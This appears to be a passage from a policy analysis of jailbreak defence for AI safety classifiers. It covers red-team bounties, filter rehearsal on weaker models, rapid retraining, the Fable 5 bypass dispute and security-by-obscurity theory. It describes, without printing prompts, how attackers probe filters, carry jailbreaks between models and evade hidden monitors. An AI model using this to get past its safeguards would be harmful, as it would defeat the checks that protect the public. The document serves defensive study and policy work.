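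Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning one that got it to answer all eight questions. But the same paper elsewhere defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions, and the one serious attack would meet that definition. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) calls the result Anthropic's first with no universal jailbreaks, although nobody had found one in the 2024 prototype's bounty either.

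Contests can miss strong attackers. No tester in the programme got the third system to answer all eight questions with a single jailbreak, but experts outside it did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The automated search published in February 2026 later got past Anthropic's latest biology classifier on almost every request that Zhu and colleagues tried. Anthropic had learnt a great deal from its testers about manual attacks, but less about automated ones.

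### What only ordinary traffic can teach

Paid attackers cannot show a company how often its filter refuses ordinary users' requests. Cunningham and colleagues set the previous-generation system and the newer exchange classifier to refuse the same share of conversations, 0.1%, in the public dataset WildChat. But in Anthropic's real traffic, the older system refused almost twice as many requests as the newer one.

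Measuring such low rates also takes a lot of traffic. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a sample of 5,000 conversations would contain two or three refusals. To estimate the rate to within about 10%, a company needs around 100 refusals, and so about 200,000 requests. Anthropic got its figure from a shadow deployment, which ran the final system on a month of real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and recorded its verdicts without affecting users. A company can therefore use real traffic to measure a new filter's false-alarm rate before the public can probe it.

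A shadow deployment gives numbers, but the company still has to decide which refusals were mistakes. For example, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. It then rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by 85% after the August update. If the new classifier catches as much harmful content as the old one, about 85 of every 100 earlier fallbacks had interrupted a request that Anthropic is now willing to let Fable 5 answer.

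The update mostly helped healthcare professionals and people with everyday questions about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the less capable Opus 5. Anthropic credits the new rules and the experts, and does not claim to have trained the classifier on users' conversations. But it almost certainly needed some sample of ordinary use to learn which everyday questions mattered most and to measure the 85%.

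A company learns much less from public traffic about the attacks its filter misses than about the harmless questions it blocks. Blocked questions appear in the logs, and users may complain about them. A successful attacker has no reason to complain, and the filter has not flagged the exchange, so the company finds it only through another safeguard, such as a later search of stored conversations, or if somebody reports it. Public use therefore helps a company make its filter less annoying more than it helps make it stronger. But a company that removes false alarms in some places can block more where attackers get through, without raising the total number of false alarms.

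### Rehearsing on a weaker model

A company can also test a new filter on a model where the stakes are lower. In April 2026 Anthropic was keeping its most powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, on limited release because of its cybersecurity capabilities. The company planned to try new safeguards on less capable models first, starting with Claude Opus 4.7. That model's filters blocked prohibited or high-risk cybersecurity requests, and Anthropic intended to use what it learnt from them to release models like Mythos more broadly. During training, it had also experimented with making Opus 4.7 worse at cyber tasks specifically. Security professionals who needed help that the filters blocked could apply to a verification programme.

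The case for trying a filter on a weaker model first is that mistakes do less harm. Somebody who gets past the filter on Opus 4.7 gets Opus 4.7's help with hacking, which is less useful than Mythos's. Meanwhile, the company sees how its filter handles millions of real programmers. Those lessons should carry over almost completely to the stronger model, since a programmer fixing a login page would ask both models much the same questions.

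But attackers rehearse too, and Zhu and colleagues' experiment suggests that some of their techniques will carry over. Suppose attackers find *n* jailbreaks during the rehearsal, the company notices and repairs a share *d* of them, and each of the others has a chance *s* of still working on the stronger model. On average, the attackers then start with

*n*(1 − *d*)*s*

working jailbreaks on the day the stronger model comes out. 0DIN's catalogue suggested that between 12% and 70% of jailbreaks survive a change of model. If attackers find ten and the company catches eight, between 0.2 and 1.4 will survive. If it catches only two, the range is from 1 to 5.6. The company's ability to notice successful attacks matters a great deal, and this is what attackers reduce when they save their best techniques.

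As with saved jailbreaks, this head start is most useful against a filter that takes a long time to break. The worst arrangement is one where the company collects statistics on attacks but doesn't fix the weaknesses they expose, because attackers still get the practice.

The company also learns nothing from public use about skilled hackers who don't bother with Opus 4.7 because they find it too weak, though those hackers get no practice from it either.

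Fable 5's filters have to work now, whatever Anthropic learns from them, because the company's own tests indicate that the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. Some people would treat practice as almost the only reason to make current models resist jailbreaks, which was a reasonable view when the models were weaker. If a model can add little to what criminals can already do, stopping them has little direct benefit, and the company should choose defences that teach it something for later. Removing a risky feature from the developer platform, for instance, might block a few attacks without teaching the company much about building better filters.

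About two months after the rehearsal began, Anthropic released Fable 5, which CNAS describes as a restricted version of Mythos. News of the Amazon researchers' jailbreak reached US officials within days, and Anthropic later patched the filter, so the rehearsal had not revealed every important weakness. Still, fewer of the jailbreaks in 0DIN's catalogue worked on Opus 4.8 than on Opus 4.7. That would be consistent with Anthropic learning from its users, or with its own staff continuing to work on the filters.

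### Retraining from a few examples

Once a company knows about a jailbreak, it may be able to repair the filter quickly. *Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024) argued that a company could watch for new jailbreaks and block each family after seeing a few examples, instead of trying to build a filter that resists everything from the start. In this method, a language model writes many variations on each observed jailbreak, and the defender trains a classifier on those variations.

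With only one example of each kind of attack, the best version cut the success rate of similar attacks more than 240-fold and of less similar ones more than 15-fold. An attack that had worked half the time would work about 0.2% of the time in the first case and about 3% in the second. The variations matter most because a classifier trained on hundreds of altered prompts should be harder to evade by rewording than OpenAI's 2023 update to GPT-3.5 was.

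That experiment used the models and attacks of two years ago. Later work suggests that companies do retrain in roughly this way, as Sangfor did with its six successive filters. Anthropic also seems to train its classifiers on what its testers send. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work had never been used to train the classifiers, which implies that other testers' work had been.

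If fast retraining on one example of a jailbreak is enough to block most similar ones, an attacker who posts a technique, or uses it carelessly, may lose its variants too. This favours the defender when jailbreaks are used in the open, but it doesn't help against one the company has never seen. Each hurried repair may also block some harmless requests, and the company then needs ordinary traffic again to find out how many.

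### From report to repair

A defender's response time is the sum of several delays. Someone has to notice the jailbreak and tell the company, and an employee has to read the report and reproduce the attack, before engineers can retrain the filter and install it everywhere. Faster retraining hardly helps if retraining takes two days but the report goes unread for three months.

iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item published on 5 December, describes a security researcher who reported two jailbreaks of Claude to Anthropic, which marked them as "resolved". A few days before the company's stock-market debut, which Matthews (2026) dates to 19 November in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, he retried one and found that the same prompts still worked. The researcher says that Anthropic did not answer his messages, and that even a basic list of banned prompts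 would have stopped the attack.

The researcher is almost certainly David Kuszmar. His July article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (Kuszmar, 2026), described how he had got past the safeguards of nearly all the major language models. The jailbreak he retested was already public. CERT/CC, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, had listed a jailbreak of the same name in April 2025, with Claude, ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and DeepSeek among the affected products. If his account is right, the technique still worked about 19 months after that warning.

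This is one person's account of his own test, and its importance depends on what the prompts got the model to answer. The answers he got for the July article ranged from recipes for petrol bombs and methamphetamine to advice on enriching uranium for weapons. Anthropic's strongest classifiers guard against help with weapons of mass destruction, so a petrol-bomb recipe would show a gap in the model's refusal behaviour but little about those classifiers. CERT/CC rated the jailbreak on its own as low severity. Perhaps Anthropic fixed the problem and it came back with a newer model. Retesting old jailbreaks on each new model, as OpenAI does, can catch problems that return this way.

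Other AI companies are slow to fix flaws too. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University found that a jailbreak known for more than seven months still worked on many leading chatbots, Futurism reported in 2025. Ordinary software has the same problem. The security firm Alt Security told Matthews that developers had fixed the five flaws it had made public in tools built on an Anthropic standard, but had not yet fixed many of the dozens it had reported privately. Publicity may have made the developers act faster, which would weaken the case for reporting jailbreaks privately.

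CNAS proposes that two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, set up a permanent process for jailbreak reports. They would reproduce each attack and its variants, test it on other companies' models, judge how serious it is and decide when it is safe to publish. This would help most with jailbreaks that work on several companies' products, because a researcher would no longer have to persuade each company separately. It would also give somebody outside each company a record of which attacks the company had declared fixed, and a way to check that they were.

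## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model behind two sets of safeguards

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions that differed only in their safeguards. The public version had strong filters, and the version for vetted organisations had fewer. An attacker who practises on a consumer product usually can't be sure that the technique will also work on a more dangerous system. In this case the dangerous model was already behind the consumer filter, so anyone who fully defeated it would have had roughly what Anthropic was offering only to vetted organisations.

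### The launch

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for cyber defenders and companies that run critical software. Fable 5 had classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, the request went to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and the user saw a notice. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Mythos 5.

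The partners had been using an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, since April. Kahn (2026) reports in the Fortune article *‘Fix this code’* that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks UK AISI uses to test hacking skills. The difference between the two versions therefore mattered most in cybersecurity.

SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports the results of pre-launch tests. An automated attacker with up to 400 turns per task succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8, although most of the tasks were simple. A public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts and produced two jailbreaks, each for a single task. One outside partner tried 30 published techniques on harmful cyber requests, and none worked.

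Anthropic had also arranged a private rehearsal in which two testing firms attacked Fable 5's filters on a weaker model, Opus 4.8. One firm, Trajectory Labs, spent five days on an earlier version of the filters and got the system to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. The other spent 20 hours trying to get help with ransomware and failed. UK AISI broke the final version for single exchanges within hours but failed to complete a long malicious task. The institute warned against using its times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had little time to test and had to adapt its methods to a new kind of task.

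Users soon complained about false alarms. An IBM security researcher wrote that Fable 5 refused anything even loosely related to security, including reading a blog post. Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, which could still be almost 50,000 in every million. Each time, the user saw where the filter had acted, so Fable 5 gave attackers plenty of the information that premise 1 requires.

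### Pliny's claim

Pliny the Liberator's announcement came shortly after the launch. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic replied that these did not show a jailbreak of its safety systems because, in its view, Pliny had only coaxed the model past its own refusals, and separate classifiers guard the most dangerous subjects. The company also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

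The security writer Bruce Schneier disagreed, writing in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that people had got round the restriction within days. The disagreement is partly about the word "jailbreak". Refusal behaviour is also a safety filter, so Pliny probably did jailbreak part of Fable 5. But nobody has published an answer from that episode that would have helped with a serious attack. Anthropic reviewed recent use and found no sign that anyone had obtained dangerous content, though such a review can miss whatever the classifiers missed.

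### The Amazon report and the export controls

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that the events that took Fable 5 offline began on the evening of Thursday 11 June, when Amazon called US officials to share a report in which its researchers had got past the model's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it stood to lose money if the model went offline. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

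Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, and failed. At 5:21 that afternoon, the company received an export-control directive, a type of order that normally limits the sale of sensitive technology abroad. It barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The company could not reliably check users' nationality at login, so it switched both models off for everyone, a little over three days after Fable 5's public release.

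The next day, David Sacks, a presidential adviser on science and technology, gave the administration's account. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports him saying that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks considered any bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon to be serious, and wanted the controls lifted once Anthropic fixed the filter. An official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, which explains why the government didn't act against other companies whose models had similar weaknesses.

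The government's concern was reasonable even if the bypass had obtained little so far. Only filters separated the public from a model that Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release two months earlier. If one group could get through them within days, another might soon get further. The news site Semafor also reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said that officials had not raised this in their talks about Fable, and a leak of the restricted model would be little evidence of how strong the public filter was.

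Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that the bypass was narrow and had found only minor flaws that were already known. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all releases of leading models. A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials had given it 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat. Both sides agree that Anthropic declined to withdraw the model voluntarily, but they disagree about whether it had a fair chance to repair the filter first. Each side had an interest in its own version, and some people spoke to reporters anonymously.

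Most of the outside experts who spoke up supported Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and called for the government to lift the controls. She thought the researchers had obtained ordinary defensive work that every security team needs from AI. Kahn reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter to the same effect. But Anthropic had chosen Moussouris as a reviewer, and many of the signatories presumably wanted to use the model in their work.

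Others doubted the government's motives. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner had pointed to the administration's open hostility towards Anthropic. The company was already suing the Pentagon in a dispute over autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that earlier quarrels had anything to do with the order.

### What the bypass obtained

Anthropic then spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. It reported that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, its small, cheap model.

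The claim is fairly good evidence that Amazon's report revealed no capability that attackers didn't already have. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, but others can easily check the claim, and the open letter had already made much the same point about other companies' models.

The result is weaker evidence of what the bypass could have obtained. Amazon's researchers used code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws (Willison, 2026, quoting Moussouris). If a weaker model can find every flaw in a test, the test cannot show how much more a stronger model could find. Measuring that would require using the same bypass on flaws that only Mythos can find.

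The main disagreement was therefore about how to judge a bypass. Anthropic judged it by what the researchers had obtained, and the government by what the model behind the filter could do. Anthropic's measure is better for estimating the harm already done. The government's makes more sense if small bypasses often lead to larger ones, but neither side published evidence on how often that happens.

### The safety margin at work

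Anthropic also argued that the safety margin had worked, because the bypass was a minor jailbreak that stayed within it.

A margin can limit the harm from a bypass. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and requests become seriously harmful at 80. With a threshold of 70, the margin is 10 points. A bypass that lowers every score by 25 points then lets through requests that would normally score up to 95, many of them harmful. With a threshold of 40, the margin is 40 points, and the same bypass lets through only requests that would normally score below 65, none of them seriously harmful. In general, a bypass that lowers scores by *k* points reaches seriously harmful material only if *k* is larger than the margin.

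Real classifiers' scores only estimate harm, and a universal jailbreak may lower a very harmful request's score as easily as a mild one's. A wide margin also does little to stop an attacker who needs only material that falls within it, since some steps of a harmful project look harmless on their own.

The margin has another drawback, which bears on premise 1. In the example, moving the threshold from 70 to 40 blocks every honest request that scores between the two. Some of the people who made those requests will rephrase them and try again, as about two-thirds of refused users did in Grosse and Ebert's survey. A wide margin gives many more people a reason to practise on the filter, even though what they learn is about a boundary far from the dangerous material.

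After the model's return, Anthropic published a list of what the cyber classifiers should block, in four categories:

- *Prohibited use*, such as making ransomware or sabotaging a power station, which the classifiers should always block.
- *High-risk dual use*, such as developing exploits or finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find. Security professionals do this work too, but Fable 5 blocks it because Anthropic cannot yet tell well enough who is asking.
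- *Low-risk dual use*, such as finding flaws that other models can already find. Fable 5 allows many of these requests but blocks a large fraction of them as part of the safety margin.
- *Benign use*, such as debugging or repairing a known flaw, which the classifiers block only by mistake.

Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained belongs in the last two categories, which supports Anthropic's account. The code showing how to exploit a flaw is harder to place, because Anthropic counts exploit development as high-risk. That one result arguably came from beyond the margin, even though a much weaker model could have produced it. Anthropic also published these definitions only after the dispute they would help settle.

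### The repair

Anthropic trained a new classifier for the behaviour in Amazon's report. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The company also said that government testers found both the old and new safeguards extremely strong.

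A 99% block rate would be weak protection if an attacker could keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The protection also depends on Anthropic noticing repeated attempts, and on the claim that the few answers that get through are of little use. For Mythos-class models, the company now keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests.

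The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In June, Moussouris had written that nobody could meaningfully fix the bypass and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic's figures suggest that she was right about the effect on defenders but wrong that the bypass couldn't be fixed, at least for the exact technique in the report. In July she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that got in defenders' way while attackers carried on.

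The episode gives some support to premise 2, since the technique spread even though Amazon reported it privately to the government. By 15 June the press was describing it in detail. Fable 5 was offline by then and came back with the new classifier in place, so the public had almost no chance to use the technique, which counts against premise 4. The public would have more opportunity to use most jailbreaks, because companies rarely switch off a model while they repair its filter.

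On premise 5, the defenders clearly gained something. Anthropic had not blocked this behaviour despite thousands of hours of testing before launch, and it learnt of the problem within days of the release. But it learnt this from a partner's research team, which it could have invited to test the filter privately. Kahn found it unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards and when Amazon first contacted Anthropic.

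### A scale for severity

The dispute might have been shorter if Anthropic and the government had agreed beforehand on what makes a jailbreak serious. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

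| Axis | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The answers match an expert's work or greatly speed up experts | Existing tools already do as much |
| Breadth | The technique works for many kinds of attack | It works on a single software flaw |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works almost at once, with little skill | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | The technique is public, or very easy to find | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted person is keeping it confidential |

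The four scores add up to an initial level. Reviewers can raise it, for instance if a repair will take a long time, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

Suppose somebody posts a jailbreak that gives expert-level help with many kinds of cyberattack and works at the first attempt. It gets the highest score on every axis and is rated CJS-4. A year later, free models give the same help to anyone who asks. The jailbreak still works, but its capability gain is now zero, so it drops to CJS-0. Anthropic makes the same point with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before then would have been serious, but today every security scanner can detect it.

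Based on Anthropic's findings, Amazon's bypass would probably have zero capability gain and be rated CJS-0, however easy it was to use. The draft therefore reflects Anthropic's position in the June dispute. That doesn't make it wrong, and Amazon helped to write it, but a government worried about what a bypass might lead to would also want a way to score that.

The scale also underrates jailbreaks that attackers save for later. If an attacker spends months finding a jailbreak and tells nobody, it scores zero for discoverability, even though the attacker may intend to use it. The discoverability axis measures how easily others could obtain the technique, which helps in deciding how quickly to respond to a report but is less useful for estimating what a patient attacker could do. Reviewers could correct for this by raising the level, but only if they learnt that the jailbreak existed.

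### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

Anthropic released the next version, Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September. The model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak. The new model was better at hacking than Fable 5, so Anthropic kept a wide safety margin, though the company had reduced false alarms since Fable 5's launch.

Fable 5.1 also lets all users look for flaws in source code. In June, the government took Fable 5 offline after researchers got it to do much the same thing. Either Anthropic had become more confident that this work helps defenders more than attackers, or other models had become so good at it that blocking it achieved little. The change makes it harder to argue that the original bypass was dangerous in itself, though the filter might still have failed in worse ways.

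Outside testing may have weakened. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong) reports that UK AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before release, although it had tested Mythos 5. The institute had come closest to a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. If it also had no early access to Fable 5.1's filters, the absence of a known critical jailbreak is a little less reassuring. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a later version that still sends many flagged requests to less capable models.

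### Whether anyone learnt a bypass on Opus 4.7

Anthropic tried out its cyber filters on Claude Opus 4.7 in April, before it released Fable 5. If consumer filters train attackers, one would expect some people to have practised on Opus 4.7 and then used what they learnt on Fable 5. As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that anyone learnt to bypass Fable 5's filters this way.

Amazon's bypass is an unlikely candidate. The researchers sent their requests to Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model in the same test, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they had developed the technique earlier. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.7 could produce the same exploit demonstration, and said that other public models could find the flaws without a bypass. If Opus 4.7 did this work when asked directly, it had no block for anyone to practise getting round. The same would be true of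 any bypass that only unlocked requests within Fable 5's safety margin that Opus 4.7 already allowed.

Pliny's case doesn't help answer the question either. Anthropic says Pliny got past the model's refusals but not its classifiers. SecurityWeek's article does not report where Pliny developed the methods.

The 11 jailbreaks in 0DIN's catalogue that worked on Fable 5 are the closest thing to evidence. The firm already had all of them when the model came out, so old techniques did work on the new model. But 0DIN reports only how many jailbreaks worked on each model. It does not say whether these 11 had also worked on Opus 4.7, or whether they got past Fable 5's classifiers or only its refusals. It also does not say where people first found them, so some may be older than Opus 4.7 or come from another company's model.

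UK AISI's work shows more clearly that experience carries over, since its testers succeeded by adapting existing methods. But they are professionals who have attacked many systems, often with the companies' cooperation, and they might have done as well if no consumer had ever used Opus 4.7. The failure of the 30 published techniques suggests that experience does not carry over, at least for people who only copy what others have posted.

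The lack of evidence would count for more if somebody had looked thoroughly. An attacker who had learnt something on Opus 4.7 would have no reason to announce it, and outsiders cannot see the logs. Anthropic could compare successful attacks on Fable 5 with earlier requests to Opus 4.7 from the same accounts. But its new 30-day rule covers only Mythos-class models, so it may have no record of what some business customers tried on Opus 4.7.

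## When secrecy helps a defender: theory and earlier filters

Users of Claude Fable 5 can see when a filter has acted, and anyone can read Anthropic's list of what its cyber classifiers should block. Anthropic could have revealed less, but security engineers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether withholding such information makes a defence stronger. Several older kinds of filter provide some evidence.

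### Kerckhoffs's principle and the missing key

The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher system should stay secure even if everything about it is public except the key, the secret number used to encode and decode messages. An enemy who captures the code machine and its manual, but not the key, should still be unable to read the messages.

The principle allows secrets but limits which ones a system may depend on. *Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP, gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than designs. People can use different keys at different times and places, so losing one does limited damage. And if they choose a key at random, they can calculate how hard it is to guess. A computer trying a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try every 128-bit key, a common length today.

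A learned filter has no real equivalent of a cryptographic key. Its weights, the numbers set in training, are usually secret, but every user faces the same weights, changing them takes retraining, and nobody can calculate how much work it takes to get past them. FAR.AI had to run attacks to estimate the cost of a jailbreak. An attacker also doesn't need to recover the weights exactly. Although a guess at a key is normally useless if it is wrong by one bit, a rough copy of a filter, like the ones Yao and colleagues made for less than $85, may be good enough for planning an attack.

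The threshold is easier to change, but it gives an attacker little to guess. A secret choice among 1,000 thresholds contains only about 10 bits of information, and most of the 1,000 would block far too much or far too little to be usable.

A company could add randomness by training three classifiers and picking one at random for each request. An attacker couldn't predict which one would check the next attempt, but could keep retrying until the weakest came up. If a harmful request has an independent 1% chance of getting past each classifier, an attacker who retries until all three have checked it has about a 3% chance of getting past at least one. Running all three on every request would be much more secure, but it would also block harmless requests that any of the three wrongly flagged.

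A customer's login is a true key, but it controls who gets a less filtered system and doesn't strengthen the filter itself. AI filters therefore can't meet Kerckhoffs's standard. A company can still use the standard for planning by assuming that attackers will eventually know how the filter behaves and asking how much protection would be left.

### Swire's model

The legal scholar Peter Swire asked why cryptographers distrust secrecy while armies depend on it. In a draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), he compared a pit covered with leaves with a hidden camera. The pit catches the first trespasser, but everyone who sees or hears of the fall walks round it afterwards. The camera can record a hundred trespassers without any of them learning it is there.

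Swire's finished model, published in 2004, has five factors: how well the defence works against a first attack, how many attacks there are, how much attackers learn from each one, how well attackers communicate with each other, and whether the defender can change the defence. The main idea, as summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, is that secrecy works best when each attack is like a first attack.

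The best consumer AI filters do well against first attempts. Before Fable 5 launched, a partner tried 30 published techniques on it, and none worked. An undisclosed feature might stop even more attackers the first time they encounter it.

But attackers make a great many attempts. In 2001 the US military reported more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers. Anthropic's public challenge in 2025 drew 300,000 chats in a week. Swire imagines a program with twelve ways in, eleven of which make it freeze for good. A hacker with one copy runs a serious risk of losing it, but a hacker with a dozen copies can try every route. Chatbot accounts serve the same purpose for attackers who buy them in bulk.

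Attackers learn from a refusal because it shows them that a request was blocked. They learn less from a monitor that marks an account for later review without changing the reply, but the monitor stays hidden only if the company is careful about acting on what it finds. Closing an account minutes after a single request, for example, gives the user a strong hint about what the monitor was looking for. British codebreakers faced a similar problem during the First World War, when they read a German telegram offering Mexico an alliance against the United States. They went to great trouble to make the leak seem to come from Mexico, so that Germany wouldn't realise its code had been broken.

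Attackers' learning is also hard to measure. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, warned that defenders who underestimate it make bad decisions, such as assuming that attackers will need weeks to work something out. Swire agreed in a comment that it is often hard to estimate. Kaneko and Baldwin's bits per query measure what one reply reveals, but not what an experienced attacker already knows from other systems.

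Attackers who communicate can use each other's discoveries. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, a study of software flaws, found that full public disclosure made attacks start sooner, spread faster and reach more of the potential victims than limited disclosure did. But the security experts Swire interviewed thought knowledge of attacks often spread surprisingly slowly. Many attackers followed someone else's script and were stuck if one step failed. The people on crime forums who complained that jailbreaks no longer worked seem to have been in much the same position.

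The last factor favours AI companies. If the owner of the pit fills it in and digs another elsewhere, the next trespasser is again making a first attack. An AI company can do something similar by retraining a classifier. Swire adds that a defender should make a change only when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Alsuhibany et al. cite an estimate of about €15,000 for an organisation's first year with a new spam filter. For an AI company, the expense is probably a smaller drawback than the honest requests blocked by a hurriedly retrained classifier.

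Dave Aitel, a security researcher, thought the comparison with physical attacks was misleading. Aitel (2004) pointed out in *Re: Security & Obscurity* that hackers normally study a program on their own machines, where they can run it as often as they like and reset it each time, so counting attacks means little. Aitel named web applications as one of the few exceptions, because they run on somebody else's computers. Most leading AI models do too, so Swire's model may fit them better than it fitted the software of 2004, though Aitel's objection still applies to any filter that people can download.

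The 2004 article also sorts information by whom its disclosure helps:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Different facts about one AI filter belong in different cells. Anyone can find out which broad subjects the filter blocks by asking about them, so a list of those subjects is close to public domain. General methods for building classifiers probably belong under open source, since other companies can use them and an attacker gains little. The signs that lead a company to investigate an account belong under military secrets. A working jailbreak belongs under information sharing, because other companies need it to repair their own filters but criminals could use it too.

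Swire thought disclosure helped defenders most when many third parties had to install a fix and could not be told about it without also alerting attackers. An AI company that runs its own classifier can fix it without telling users. In that respect, the company is more like an army than a software maker with millions of copies to patch.

### Anderson's equivalence result

In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, proved mathematically that openness helps attackers and defenders equally under ideal conditions. He calls a system "open" if people can easily examine it for flaws and "closed" if they can't.

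The proof starts with a system that has many flaws, some easier to find than others. Testers find the easy ones first, so progress slows down. After *t* hours of testing and repair, the chance that the next hour turns up a flaw is about

*K*/*t*

where *K* depends on how good the system was to begin with. Now suppose the owner closes the system, which makes every flaw *λ* times harder to find. If this hampers only the attackers, their chance of success in an hour falls to *K*/(*λt*). But if the friendly testers had to work under the same handicap, their *t* hours achieved only as much as *t*/*λ* hours of open testing. The attackers' chance is then

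*K*/(*λ* × *t*/*λ*) = *K*/*t*

and closing the system has made no difference.

AI companies seem to escape this, because their own staff can examine the filter from the inside while the public has only black-box access. Anderson argues that outside testing soon outweighs inside testing. Suppose 50 employees test a filter for 500 hours each, and being outside makes flaws 100 times harder to find. With no other testing, keeping the filter closed makes it 100 times harder to attack. If 20,000 outsiders then spend 200 hours each and report everything they find, their 4 million hours equal 40,000 inside hours, more than the employees' 25,000. If the filter were open, they would count as the full 4 million. The closed filter is therefore only about 1.6 times harder to attack than the open one would be.

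That calculation depends on the outsiders reporting what they find. If they report nothing and the company doesn't notice their successes, the advantage of staying closed remains 100-fold. People who jailbreak a chatbot for criminal purposes don't report it, so secrecy probably helps an AI company more than Anderson's ideal case suggests.

Anderson assumes that a system has enough flaws for statistics to work, that the flaws are independent, that people find them at random and that the owner fixes each one immediately. The first assumption seems to hold for AI filters, given the 60,000 exploits in Gray Swan's competition, but the other three clearly do not.

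Jailbreaks are related, so retraining on one example can block a whole family of similar attacks, which favours the defender. But when a secret system has related flaws, finding one can also quickly lead attackers to others. Anderson describes this happening to the processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs. Few outsiders had examined them in about 20 years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. A filter that has survived because nobody outside knew about it could fail in the same way.

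Attackers also choose where to search rather than searching at random. Anderson compares them to bandits in the Wild West, who could gather to attack any one bank while the sheriff had to defend them all. Some attackers are also highly motivated. When Sky TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany who could no longer watch it legally worked hard to break the encryption. Anderson says that hostile testers like these often find far more flaws than the vendor's paid evaluators.

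Repairs are often slow. On average, IBM used to fix a flaw in its mainframe software the eighth time somebody reported it. One company spent the whole notice period Anderson's team gave it arguing about which department was to blame.

A very large number of rare flaws favours the attacker even more. Suppose a system has a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find. Anyone who searches will find one about every 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will find and fix about 1,000, so there is a 0.1% chance that these include the one the attacker finds next. If jailbreaks were like this, repairing them one at a time would be almost pointless, and the company would need repairs that each remove thousands. That is a strong reason to retrain on many variations of an attack instead of blocking a particular prompt.

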